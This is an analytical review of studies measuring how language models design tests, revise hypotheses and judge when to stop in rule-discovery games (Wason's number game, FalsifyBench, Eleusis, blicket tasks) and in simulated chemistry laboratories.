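Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument that positive tests can refute a hypothesis, but they keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are "generally broad". Some are broad, such as "at least one odd", which covers seven-eighths of all triples, so a guess will often be too narrow for positive tests to refute. But "all cube numbers" covers almost no triples, so positive tests can refute many wrong guesses about it.

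Thinking could therefore have helped the models choose better positive tests, interpret the answers, or both. Without thinking, the Qwen3 models wrote about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, barely enough to state a triple or a short rule. With thinking, they wrote about a thousand, enough to compare a new guess with every earlier answer. Because guesses carried no penalty, a model that kept changing its guess also had more chances to find the right rule.

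The higher ratios without thinking may also be partly accidental. A model that guesses "all prime" and then proposes 7-9-11, overlooking that 9 is not prime, has run a negative test by mistake. That test counts toward the I:C ratio just as a deliberate attempt to refute the guess would.

A smaller experiment suggests that the models tested one-sidedly partly because they considered too few alternative rules. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. The models got only five guesses and four tests. Their I:C ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main game. The shorter games may explain some of the difference, but a model given the other rules can also look for a triple that fits some of them and not others.

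Higher ratios were also modestly correlated with success in this experiment (0.34). The data included runs with a prompt that encouraged negative tests. That prompt doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio but left its success rate unchanged at 79%.

Positive testing probably makes models miss some rules, especially when their guess is too narrow. But the baseline results don't show that it is the main cause of failure, and the Qwen3 models show that a model can improve a lot while running fewer negative tests. Experiments that change how a model tests are better evidence of cause than comparisons between models, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried to do this with their other prompts.

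### Finding evidence and using it

An earlier study, *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), separated the choice of tests from the conclusions that models drew from them. It gave models 50 hidden rules about three numbers, with up to 30 tests and one final guess per rule. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50. Confirmation bias was a common failure. For example, a model might learn that three equal numbers fit the rule and keep testing equal numbers, when it should have checked whether the rule was that the numbers never decrease.

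Banatt and colleagues then gave each model the tests and answers that another model had collected, without that model's reasoning, and asked for the rule. OpenAI's o1-mini had found 13 rules when it ran its own tests. When given the tests run by a version of GPT-4o, it found 19, more than any model found in the full game. So o1-mini was better at working out rules than at collecting the evidence for them. A model that collects good evidence but is poor at working out rules from it would gain little from advice to run more negative tests.

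Some failures were unrelated to confirmation bias. DeepSeek-V2.5 repeated an average of almost ten tests per rule, even though a repeated test always gave the same answer and the prompt prohibited repeats. OpenAI's o1-preview almost never repeated a test, but it used only about eight of its 30 tests before guessing. It got 12 rules right and might have done better with more tests.

Daniel O'Leary's *Confirmation and specificity biases in large language models* (2025) is an even smaller study. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, O'Leary let models guess the rule in Wason's game twice and judged how similar the second guess was to the first. This can show whether a model sticks with an idea, but not which triples it would choose to test.

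In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave models Wason's selection task, a card puzzle. They found that models, like people, do better when the rule concerns what someone may or must do. The models' mistakes looked more like matching bias, the habit of choosing whichever cards the rule mentions, than like attempts to confirm the rule. Rules containing "not" can separate the two habits. If the rule is "a card with an A does not have a 4", someone with matching bias picks the A and the 4, which happens to be correct, while someone trying to confirm the rule picks the A and a different number, such as 7.

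These results are weak evidence of how a model experiments, because the puzzle supplies the hypothesis and ends before any card is turned over. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2023) treats the puzzle as a test of deduction, and a model can solve it even if it is bad at proposing or revising hypotheses.

### Warning models about confirmation bias

In *Numberwang*, a pilot study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the prompt told models to avoid confirmation bias, to run tests that would falsify their hypotheses or distinguish between them, and to try removing conditions before settling on an answer. Each model saw three lists of whole numbers that fit a hidden rule, and could then test five lists per round for up to 19 rounds. In every round it also had to write down six hypotheses that fit the evidence so far.

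Of the eleven models, four found none of the ten rules and five found one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found four. In about a quarter of the games, the model failed to produce output in the required format, mostly when it was one of the smaller models. The researchers name confirmation bias as the main reason for failure apart from such basic errors. Some models responded to contrary results by adding special cases to their hypothesis instead of dropping it.

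The study shows that a warning in the prompt wasn't enough for these models. It doesn't show whether the warning helped, because no group of models played without it. The researchers also didn't count positive and negative tests. With ten rules and one game per rule, the difference between three and four successes means little, and Claude found only three rules when they repeated the experiment. They had developed the prompt mainly with Claude, which may have given Claude an advantage.

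One published transcript shows a failure that more negative testing would not have fixed. The hidden rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime, and the three examples had five, three and seven items. o1-preview first guessed that the numbers shared common factors, and dropped the idea when lists without common factors also fit. It then tested negative numbers, repeated numbers, fractions, an empty list and lists with a single item. When it suspected that the numbers had to lie between −99 and 99, it tested lists containing −100 and 100, and both lists fit. These negative tests refuted its hypothesis, which is how Wason wanted his students to test theirs.

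o1-preview then announced that any list of two or more whole numbers would fit. This was too broad, and only a positive test could have shown it. The model had tried lists of zero, one, two and three items, but never four. A list of four numbers would have got a "no". The model had used only four of its 19 rounds, so it had plenty of tests left.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chose worse tests but still succeeded. The hidden rule was that no number may appear twice, and the model succeeded because it made this its leading hypothesis in the first round. One of its first five lists contained a repeated number and got a "no". After that it learned very little, and it submitted 1-2-3-4-5 in every round.

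### Confidence and the decision to stop

A tester must also decide when the evidence is good enough. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, studied this decision using Eleusis, a card game in which players look for a secret rule about which cards they may play. A rule might be "only red cards" or "the rank must be higher than that of the previous card". Each turn, the model plays one of its 12 cards and learns whether the rule allows it. It also states its best guess at the rule, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to announce the guess officially.

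A game lasts up to 30 turns. The score is 31 minus the number of turns used, minus two points for every wrong announcement. A model that has the right rule loses one point by waiting another turn, so it should announce once its chance of being right is above two-thirds. At two-thirds, the expected gain from announcing now equals the expected loss from being wrong.

Louapre tested 12 configurations on 26 rules, with three games per rule. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0, followed by the open model Kimi K2 with 16.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller of two open OpenAI models scored lowest, between 11 and 12.

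All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their guesses were often right only about 20% of the time. Announcing a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average. Most models waited until they reported at least 80% confidence before announcing a guess. This was stricter than the two-thirds threshold and made up for some of their overconfidence, but many models still announced too many wrong rules.

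The figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat, because Louapre checked the model's guess on every turn when its confidence was at least 5. A model adds 15 errors if it holds the same wrong rule for 15 turns, but once it announces the right rule, the game ends and it adds no more correct guesses. Hard rules therefore count more than easy ones. Even so, a model's stated confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether it had tested enough.

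GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. Once it had the right rule, it waited another 3.5 turns on average before announcing it, which helped keep its score about two points below Opus 4.5's. It was the best calibrated of the models and eventually found the rule in 95% of its games, with only about one wrong announcement per four games. Whether GPT-5.2 was too cautious depends on how much harm an error does. In Eleusis, a wrong announcement lowers the score as much as two more turns would. In a laboratory, where a false finding can waste months of work, GPT-5.2's extra checks might well be worthwhile.

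Louapre did not analyse which cards the models chose to play, so the study doesn't show whether they favoured positive tests. They may have, since they averaged 25 points on "only spades" but 20 on "no spades", an equally simple rule. "No spades" allows three-quarters of the deck, so a model that guesses "red cards only" after a few hearts and diamonds could keep playing red cards without learning that clubs are allowed too. But the models may simply find rules with "no" in them harder to think of.

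Some models also made their rules too complicated. In one game, the real rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs, but added that the cards must alternate between spades and diamonds and that each rank could appear only twice. Extra conditions like these narrow a hypothesis, which makes it harder to refute with positive tests.

### Newer models

These studies cover models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are much better at discovering hidden rules. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine agents on 80 simulated worlds with unknown laws. GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. The number of experiments doesn't seem to explain the gap. The DeepSeek and Kimi agents used about 90% of their budgets, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved about a third as many worlds.

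Models still find it harder to discover rules than to use them. *Witness* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, compares runs in which models were given the rules with runs in which they weren't. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60 without the rules and 98 with them, and GPT-6 Astra went from 64 to 99. General advice as long as the rules added only about four or five points. The models could use the rules almost perfectly once they had them. The comparison doesn't show whether models without the rules chose poor tests or drew the wrong conclusions from good ones.

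Positive testing is still a problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that in games where positive tests rarely help, models that rely on them more are much less likely to succeed.

Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) show how much the choice of experiment can matter for a recent model. The model had up to 16 rounds of experiments to find the law behind a force that changed over time. In one run it tracked particles long enough to see the change, and it found the law. In the other it settled on a wrong law early and then ran experiments so short that the change was too small to detect. Those experiments couldn't reveal the mistake, whether or not the model was trying to confirm its law.

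*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) measured how often agents run experiments that can separate rival explanations. The agents had to find the cause of a fault in a simulated organism. Of 6,596 experiments they ran before committing to a diagnosis, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from an alternative. Picking at random from the same experiments would have produced one that could do so 19.2% of the time.

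This measures good testing more directly than the I:C ratio, but it is demanding because the researchers used the true answer to decide which experiments counted. An agent that hasn't thought of the true fault can't deliberately test for it. But the agents came across useful evidence in nearly every session, and then ran a median of 16 more experiments. One agent suspected a component called G008, tested it in three ways, and still blamed it 14 experiments later.

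## How a model's hypotheses limit what its tests can show

Good tests can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but a language model can't finish the search until it comes up with a better hypothesis. Two tasks help show how much of a model's difficulty comes from its hypotheses and how much from its tests. One is a guessing game about word categories, and the other uses a machine that lights up when the player puts the right objects on it.

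### A guessing game with word categories

Bertolazzi and colleagues built FalsifyBench from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of categories. In WordNet, "bird" falls under "vertebrate", which falls under "animal". The hidden rule in each game is a broad category. The player sees three example words from a narrower category inside it and has 20 turns to find the rule.

On each turn, the player either tests three new words or guesses the rule. With each test, it states its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing the words. The test gets a "yes" only if all three words fit the rule. A wrong guess uses up a turn but doesn't end the game.

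In one game, the target is "animal", and the examples come from the narrower category "vertebrate": pocketed bat, skimmer (a seabird) and tarsius glis (a small primate). A player might reasonably start with the hypothesis "vertebrates". Any three vertebrates, such as salmon, frog and eagle, would get a "yes", as the hypothesis predicts. Hammer, spoon and chair would get a "no", which it also predicts. Beetle, spider and octopus would get a "yes", which would refute it. If the player then switched to "living things", it would need a positive test, such as oak, rose and fern, to learn that the new hypothesis was too broad.

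WordNet yielded 17,905 such games. The researchers picked 100 that avoid obscure categories, with five targets: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. Twelve models played all 100. Each model also acted as the judge in its own games, in separate calls with no record of earlier turns.

The judge labelled every test as positive or negative, using the player's stated hypothesis and reason. Jhaveri and colleagues' labels in the number game depended only on whether a triple fitted the stated rule. The judge's labels also take the player's intention into account, which partly answers Wetherick's objection to Wason. But each model labelled its own tests, so the labels may not mean quite the same thing across models.

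### How the twelve models tested

GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75 of the 100 games, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 68. Both are reasoning models and played in thinking mode. Among the instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41, and the others solved between 33 and 35. The smallest reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, solved 12 and 21 games, fewer than any of the instruction-tuned models.

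Language models differ in whether they run mostly positive tests. Between 66% and 82% of the instruction-tuned models' tests were positive. Several reasoning models ran mostly negative tests, with positive shares of 39.0% for GPT-5-Mini, 27.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat's share corresponds to an I:C ratio of about 2.7, whereas every configuration in the number game had a ratio below 1.

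The two games differ in too many ways to tell what explains the contrast. In the word game, the player is told when a guess is wrong, which may lead it to search more widely. A word test also counts as negative if the player expects even one of the three words not to fit its hypothesis.

Across the twelve models, those that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between models and for errors by the judge. Going from no positive tests to only positive tests divided the odds of success by about 63, which for a typical model lowers the chance of solving the game from 88% to 10%. A person had checked the judge on one test and one guess from each game, and games with an error were about as likely to end in success as games without one.

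The same pattern appears within single models. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat solved, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it failed. However, "artifact" games had the most positive testing and were also the hardest, with most models solving between 0% and 30% of them. The regression didn't account for the target category, so some of the association may come from hard games changing how the models tested.

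The researchers also had GPT-5-Mini label how H and T were related in every test. For nearly all the models, H was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted the hypothesis was 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, 53.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick, 82% of whose tests were positive. The correlation between this share and positive testing was −0.94.

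Refuting a wrong hypothesis only helps if the player can come up with a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat but solved fewer games.

### Failures that negative tests did not prevent

Two games played by GPT-5.2-Chat show the difference. In the first, the target was "body part" and the examples were thermoreceptor, lateral line and third eye. The model's hypothesis was sense organs, and after several tests it guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". After being told this was wrong, it tested more sense organs and then heart, kidney and lung. The "yes" answers for these last three refuted its hypothesis, and it guessed "anatomical body parts" on turn 7.

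In the second game, the target was "artifact" and the examples were relay, primary coil and solenoid. The model first ruled out "devices that use coils" by testing capacitor, resistor and diode, then ruled out "electrical components" by testing gear, spring and pulley. It then guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad, and later "man-made components of engineered systems", which was too narrow.

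By turn 14, the model had a "yes" for chair, desk and sofa, among other things, and a "no" for rock, tree and river. "Man-made objects" fitted every answer so far and means the same as "artifact". The model had used the words "man-made" but never tried that simpler rule. It guessed "contains the letter 'o'", then "non-living things", then "countable nouns". The last guess contradicted at least three of its results, including the "no" for cat, dog and bird. It ran out of turns without finding the rule.

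Nine of the model's 14 tests in this game counted as negative, so a shortage of negative tests doesn't explain the failure. Some of the nine were probably negative by accident. When its hypothesis was "contains the letter 'o'", the model tested "chair", "car" and "computer" and got a "yes". It then guessed that rule on the grounds that all three words contain an "o", but only "computer" does. The judge had labelled the test negative, but the model evidently treated all three words as fitting its hypothesis.

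Failed games more often contained hypotheses that only partly overlapped the target. For GPT-5.2-Chat, nearly 40% of the tests in failed games were of such hypotheses, 27 percentage points more than in solved games. The gap was 22 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 21 for GLM-5. Both positive and negative tests can refute a partly overlapping hypothesis, so these models didn't lack tests that could prove them wrong. They were stuck because they had stopped broadening their hypotheses from a narrow category toward the broad one.

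Many of the stray hypotheses were about spelling or sound instead of meaning. The researchers searched for terms such as "letter", "syllable" and "rhyme" and found at least one such hypothesis in 92.0% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, 97.6% of GLM-5's and 84.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's. These hypotheses were less common in the three models' solved games. But failed games last longer, so a model has more chances to try a spelling rule, and it may do so only after running out of better ideas. In either case, another negative test would have done little more than refute the latest spelling rule.

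Some stronger models failed even though they had reached the right rule. They dropped it too early or ran out of turns before guessing it.

### What games with too-broad hypotheses would add

Negative testing is the right policy in FalsifyBench because the examples always come from inside a broader target, so the player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow. A model that always tested words just outside its hypothesis would score well without working out which kind of test it needed. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that negative tests aren't always better, and their labels identify the turns on which a positive test could have worked. But those labels can't show what the same model would do in games that favour positive tests.

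In such a game, the hidden rule might be "vertebrates that lay eggs" and the examples robin, salmon and frog. A player who guessed "vertebrates" could test beetles, oaks and hammers and get the "no" it expected each time. Testing a dog, horse or whale would refute the guess, because the player would expect "yes" and get "no". If a benchmark mixed both kinds of game without telling the player which was which, a model that always used positive tests, or always used negative ones, would fail about half the time. A model that compared several possible rules before each test could do well in both. FalsifyBench alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.2-Chat, with 73% negative tests, compares rules in this way.

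### The blicket task

Developmental psychologists devised the blicket task to study how children work out causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough, just as either an intruder or the wind may set off a burglar alarm. Under a conjunctive rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together, just as a heart attack may require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

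In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. On each step, the model puts one object on the machine or takes one off, and the game reports whether the light is on. After at most 32 steps, the model must label each object as a blicket or not, and it succeeds only if every label is right.

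A player who assumes that one object is enough can form a hypothesis that is too broad, which is rare in FalsifyBench. Suppose the machine needs objects 5 and 7 together, but the player thinks 7 is enough. H then contains every arrangement with 7 on the machine, while T contains only those that also include 5. Putting only 7 on the machine is a positive test that would refute the hypothesis.

DeepSeek-R1 made this mistake in one published example. It added objects one by one until the light came on with object 7. When it took object 7 off and put it back, the light went off and came on again. It concluded that object 7 was the only blicket, although none of the tests it described had object 7 on the machine by itself.

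The same assumption can also lead a player to choose weak tests. Eight objects allow 256 possible sets of blickets, and with two possible rules that makes 512 hypotheses. If one blicket is enough to light the machine, trying each object alone identifies them all. If the machine needs two together, every object fails alone, and those eight results rule out none of the 247 conjunctive rules that require two or more objects. It is better to put all the objects on the machine, then take each one off and put it back in turn. Under a conjunctive rule, the light goes out whenever a blicket is missing.

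All the models GX-Chen and colleagues tested did worse with eight objects than with four, and they generally did worse with conjunctive rules than with disjunctive ones. Changing the prompt didn't remove the difference between rule types, which the researchers call a disjunctive bias.

With eight objects, a program that chose each step by its expected information gain always found the answer. It needed about 13 steps on average under conjunctive rules and 15 under disjunctive ones, so conjunctive rules are no harder for a player who considers every possibility. But random actions eliminated fewer hypotheses under conjunctive rules, which makes these rules harder for a player who acts without a plan.

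### Separating poor exploration from poor inference

A wrong answer about the blickets could mean that the model collected too little evidence or that it misread good evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues measured exploration by counting the hypotheses that still fitted the results when a model stopped testing. The table converts their average scores for the eight-object game into the number of hypotheses remaining, out of 512.

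| Player | Left under disjunctive rules | Left under conjunctive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gain program | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |
| Random actions | 30 | 64 |

Results varied widely between games around these averages, but poor exploration was clearly part of the problem. Under conjunctive rules, DeepSeek-R1 eliminated no more hypotheses than random actions did. Across models and prompts, the amount of information a model had gained best predicted right answers (correlation 0.76), while the number of different arrangements it had tried was a much weaker predictor (0.33).

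To test inference alone, the researchers gave the models records of other players' exploration and asked which objects were blickets. Under conjunctive rules, every model did better with the information-gain program's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had caused some of the wrong answers.

The program's records are consistent with only one hypothesis, so any mistake a model makes with them must be an error of inference. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly perfect with these records, even though it explored no better than chance. The other models still made mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse under conjunctive rules than under disjunctive ones. In one published answer, GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had lit the machine alone, and it concluded that object 5 wasn't a blicket, although the machine needed both objects.

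More reasoning didn't reliably improve exploration. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini eliminated hypotheses more slowly under conjunctive rules when set to reason harder. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may strengthen a model's initial preference for disjunctive explanations, but they didn't test this. Some of the skill seems to carry over between tasks, since the models Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned on the number game also improved on the blicket task.

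### Children, adults and newer models

Psychologists had already found that adults prefer disjunctive rules. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes experiments in which children and adults both first thought that a machine probably responded to individual blocks. When the evidence showed that the machine needed a combination of blocks, the children were much better at accepting this. Researchers later found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

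GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a text version of this experiment. The model first reads about tests that point to one kind of rule, and then about tests of three new objects, A, B and C, on the same machine. Neither A nor B lights the machine alone, but A and C together do. C is never tested alone, so the results don't show whether C is enough or the machine needs both A and C. Someone who has just learned that the machine needs combinations should conclude that A is a blicket. Four-year-olds mostly did, while adults and most of the models leaned towards thinking C was enough.

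Models also explored differently from children. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took about 12.4 actions on average under either kind of rule. The models generally stopped sooner and tried fewer combinations when the rule was disjunctive. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models learned the adult preference from text that adults wrote. They don't test this explanation, and they note that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms.

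The comparison with adults also depends on who chooses the tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults experimented with a machine and four objects, two of which mattered. When the rule was conjunctive, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of adults who only watched another participant's tests and results. The watchers had the same evidence, so part of the adults' earlier trouble probably came from learning from tests they hadn't chosen. It is therefore fair to call models "adult-like" when they read someone else's results, but less certain that the description fits when they run their own experiments.

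Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six models, which chose their own tests. The table shows how often each group identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
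| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules and had little difficulty with conjunctive ones. In the weaker models, the performance gap between the rules was much larger than in adults. However, the game was easy because four objects give only 32 hypotheses to tell apart.

A model may also do better simply because its prompt lists the possible rules. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) named both kinds of rule in their prompt, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard game. GX-Chen and colleagues had mentioned only "some hidden rule" in their basic prompts. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't show how much the hint contributed.

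Alderete and colleagues then tested the agents in situations the prompt didn't mention. In one, the blickets lit the machine only 70% of the time, and the agents' accuracy fell to between 73% and 77%. In another, the rule changed without warning after several successes. When the new rule required three particular objects together, an agent without special support was right in 80% of the runs where it saw evidence from after the change.

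A scaffold raised this to 100%. It took the agent through fixed stages of exploring, combining objects, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer, and alerted it when a rule that had worked seemed to stop working. In a larger follow-up, the fixed stages accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the alerts mainly kept agents from answering too early. So the agents' reasoning improved mostly because they investigated in a more orderly way, not because an alert supplied the missing hypothesis.

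### Listing hypotheses and eliminating them

In GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, the model writes down many hypotheses before it experiments, each as a short Python function that takes an arrangement of objects and returns whether the light should be on. The program discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight, even those the model may have thought unlikely. A list of 16 hypotheses therefore starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, and a list of 96 with about 6.6.

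The program then runs every function on the results so far and removes those that get any of them wrong. It shows the model the remaining hypotheses and prompts it for an action that will disprove hypotheses on the list. After each new result, the program checks the list again. If no hypotheses remain, the model must write new ones without repeating any that were eliminated. When the experiment ends, the model answers the questions with both the remaining and the eliminated hypotheses available to it.

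In the eight-object game, longer lists of hypotheses led to better exploration and more right answers, and accuracy no longer dropped under conjunctive rules. The method addresses several of the earlier failures. When "object 7" and "objects 5 and 7" are both on the list, trying 7 alone is a clear way to distinguish them. Code checks the hypotheses against the results, so the model can't keep a hypothesis by recalling a result incorrectly.

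But the prompt for writing hypotheses also included an instruction to consider only rules in which one or all of the blickets must be on the machine, which effectively names the disjunctive and conjunctive rules. The basic prompts did not include this hint, so some of the improvement may have come from it rather than from the sampling. Giving the ordinary agent the same hint would help separate the two effects.

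The blicket game also suits the method unusually well. A list of 96 covers almost a fifth of the 512 possible hypotheses, and each can be written in a line or two of code. An agent studying a cell has no such complete set to sample from, and the true explanation may be missing from any list it writes. A wrong hypothesis could then survive the tests that separate the listed ones, and the agent would have no reason to ask for more hypotheses. If the results eliminate the whole list, the agent at least learns that it needs new ones.

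## Testing and belief revision by agents in simulated laboratories

In the blicket game, a player has at most 512 hypotheses to consider. A chemistry student working out which of 15 metal ions are in an unknown solution has over 32,000 if any combination is possible, and each test uses up some of the sample.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language model agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They scored the agents' answers and examined how the agents handled hypotheses and evidence. They concluded that the agents often ignored results and rarely revised their beliefs, and that this behavior came from the underlying model rather than the scaffold around it.

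### Identifying unknown ions

In the ion task, the agent works in a simulated laboratory where it can add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity and run a flame test. A program calculates each outcome from thermodynamic data, so the agent can try mixtures that nobody scripted in advance. The agent can also look up the possible ions, their flame colours and the colours of the precipitates (solids that form in the solution) they produce. An answer counts as right only if the whole list of ions is right.

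Suppose the agent suspects that a sample contains silver. It adds chloride and gets the white precipitate it expected, but lead also forms a white precipitate with chloride. If only one of the two metals is present, adding ammonia will tell them apart, because silver chloride dissolves in ammonia and lead chloride doesn't. A sample containing silver should pass both tests, but only the ammonia test can rule out lead. Repeating the chloride test would use up more of the sample without telling the agent anything new.

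The task has three difficulty levels. The easiest has three to five common ions that react very differently, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. With the better of two scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of runs at the easiest level, 46% at the middle one and 28% at the hardest. GPT-OSS-120B never solved more than 16%, and GPT-4o never more than 6%.

The researchers class the ion task as "hypothesis-driven", along with working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and the wiring of a hidden resistor network. Four other domains involve workflows, such as running molecular simulations or operating a real atomic force microscope, where the agent mostly carries out a known procedure. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between. Agents did much better on some of the workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded every time at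 building a model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface.

### Turning a trace into a graph

A trace is the record of a run, including what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate about 620 traces in two passes. In the first pass, it labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result) or commitments to an answer. In the second, it drew arrows between them. An arrow can mean that a test addresses a hypothesis, that evidence informs a judgment or contradicts a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaces another. The model had to quote the passage that supported each label and arrow.

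In the silver example, arrows would run from "silver is present" to the chloride test, from the test to the white precipitate, and from the precipitate to the judgment "consistent with silver". If the precipitate did not dissolve in ammonia, an arrow would mark that result as contradicting the silver hypothesis. If the agent switched to lead, an arrow from the silver hypothesis to the lead hypothesis would record the revision.

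The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. They counted a hypothesis with no arrow to any test as an untested claim, and a result that informed nothing later as unused evidence. The table shows how many traces contained each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
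| Beliefs never updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a good test and read the result correctly, but failed to revise its hypothesis. The agent proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted the isopropyl ester on the grounds that simulations are approximate. An approximate simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure.

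### What the rates mean

The 26% figure is a share of all traces, including those in which no result contradicted the hypothesis, such as when the agent's first hypothesis was correct. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents revised a hypothesis after a result refuted it.

It is more informative to compare these traces with those in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, which made up 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in more traces (41%) than it left a contradiction unresolved, although the same trace can contain both. This is a better result than the overall rate suggests. A passage in the paper's appendix puts revision after refutation at only 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results match the main text.

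The 68% figure also sounds worse than it is. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that it is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that gets 20 results and has a 95% chance of using each one will still leave at least one unused in about 64% of its runs. The more results an agent collects, the more likely it is to be counted as ignoring evidence. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls and had the best results overall, has the highest rate in the table.

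The same problem affects the comparison between kinds of task. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of workflow traces, 66% of synthesis-planning traces and 60% of hypothesis-driven ones. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same undisciplined way whatever the task demands. But the annotation rules count every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been saved. A workflow produces many such messages, most of which the agent can safely ignore, whereas an unused result in the ion task is more likely to have mattered.

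Untested claims, by contrast, were more common in hypothesis-driven traces (63%) than overall (53%), even though testing matters most in these tasks. Agents also rarely tested one hypothesis in several independent ways, with rates of 10% or less in every group of domains. This is a weakness in the ion task, where many individual test results fit more than one ion, but in a workflow, one check that the simulation ran correctly may be enough.

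Some labels are harsh even in hypothesis-driven tasks. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from a spectrum that a molecule contained a benzene ring and an acetyl group, then requested a mass spectrum. In the graph, this is an untested claim because the agent didn't design a test for those groups. But a chemist might well do the same, since a molecule's mass limits which groups it can contain.

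### Checking the labels

Two experts improved the annotation instructions by reviewing the model's work on 50 traces. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 25. They agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.07, but kappa can be very low when almost all the ratings are the same, and the experts marked nearly every label as correct.

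The larger problem is that this check seems to cover only the labels and arrows the model produced. Most of the bad patterns depend on a missing arrow. If the model overlooks the link between a result and a later judgment, for example, the result looks unused. The instructions made such omissions more likely, because the model had to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, and a typical ion trace has about 39, so it may have missed links between distant parts of a run. Experts could therefore agree with almost every arrow in a graph that still makes the agent look more careless than it was.

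The annotating model was one of the three models under study. It may have judged its own traces more leniently or more perceptively, but the agreement figures don't separate those traces from the others'.

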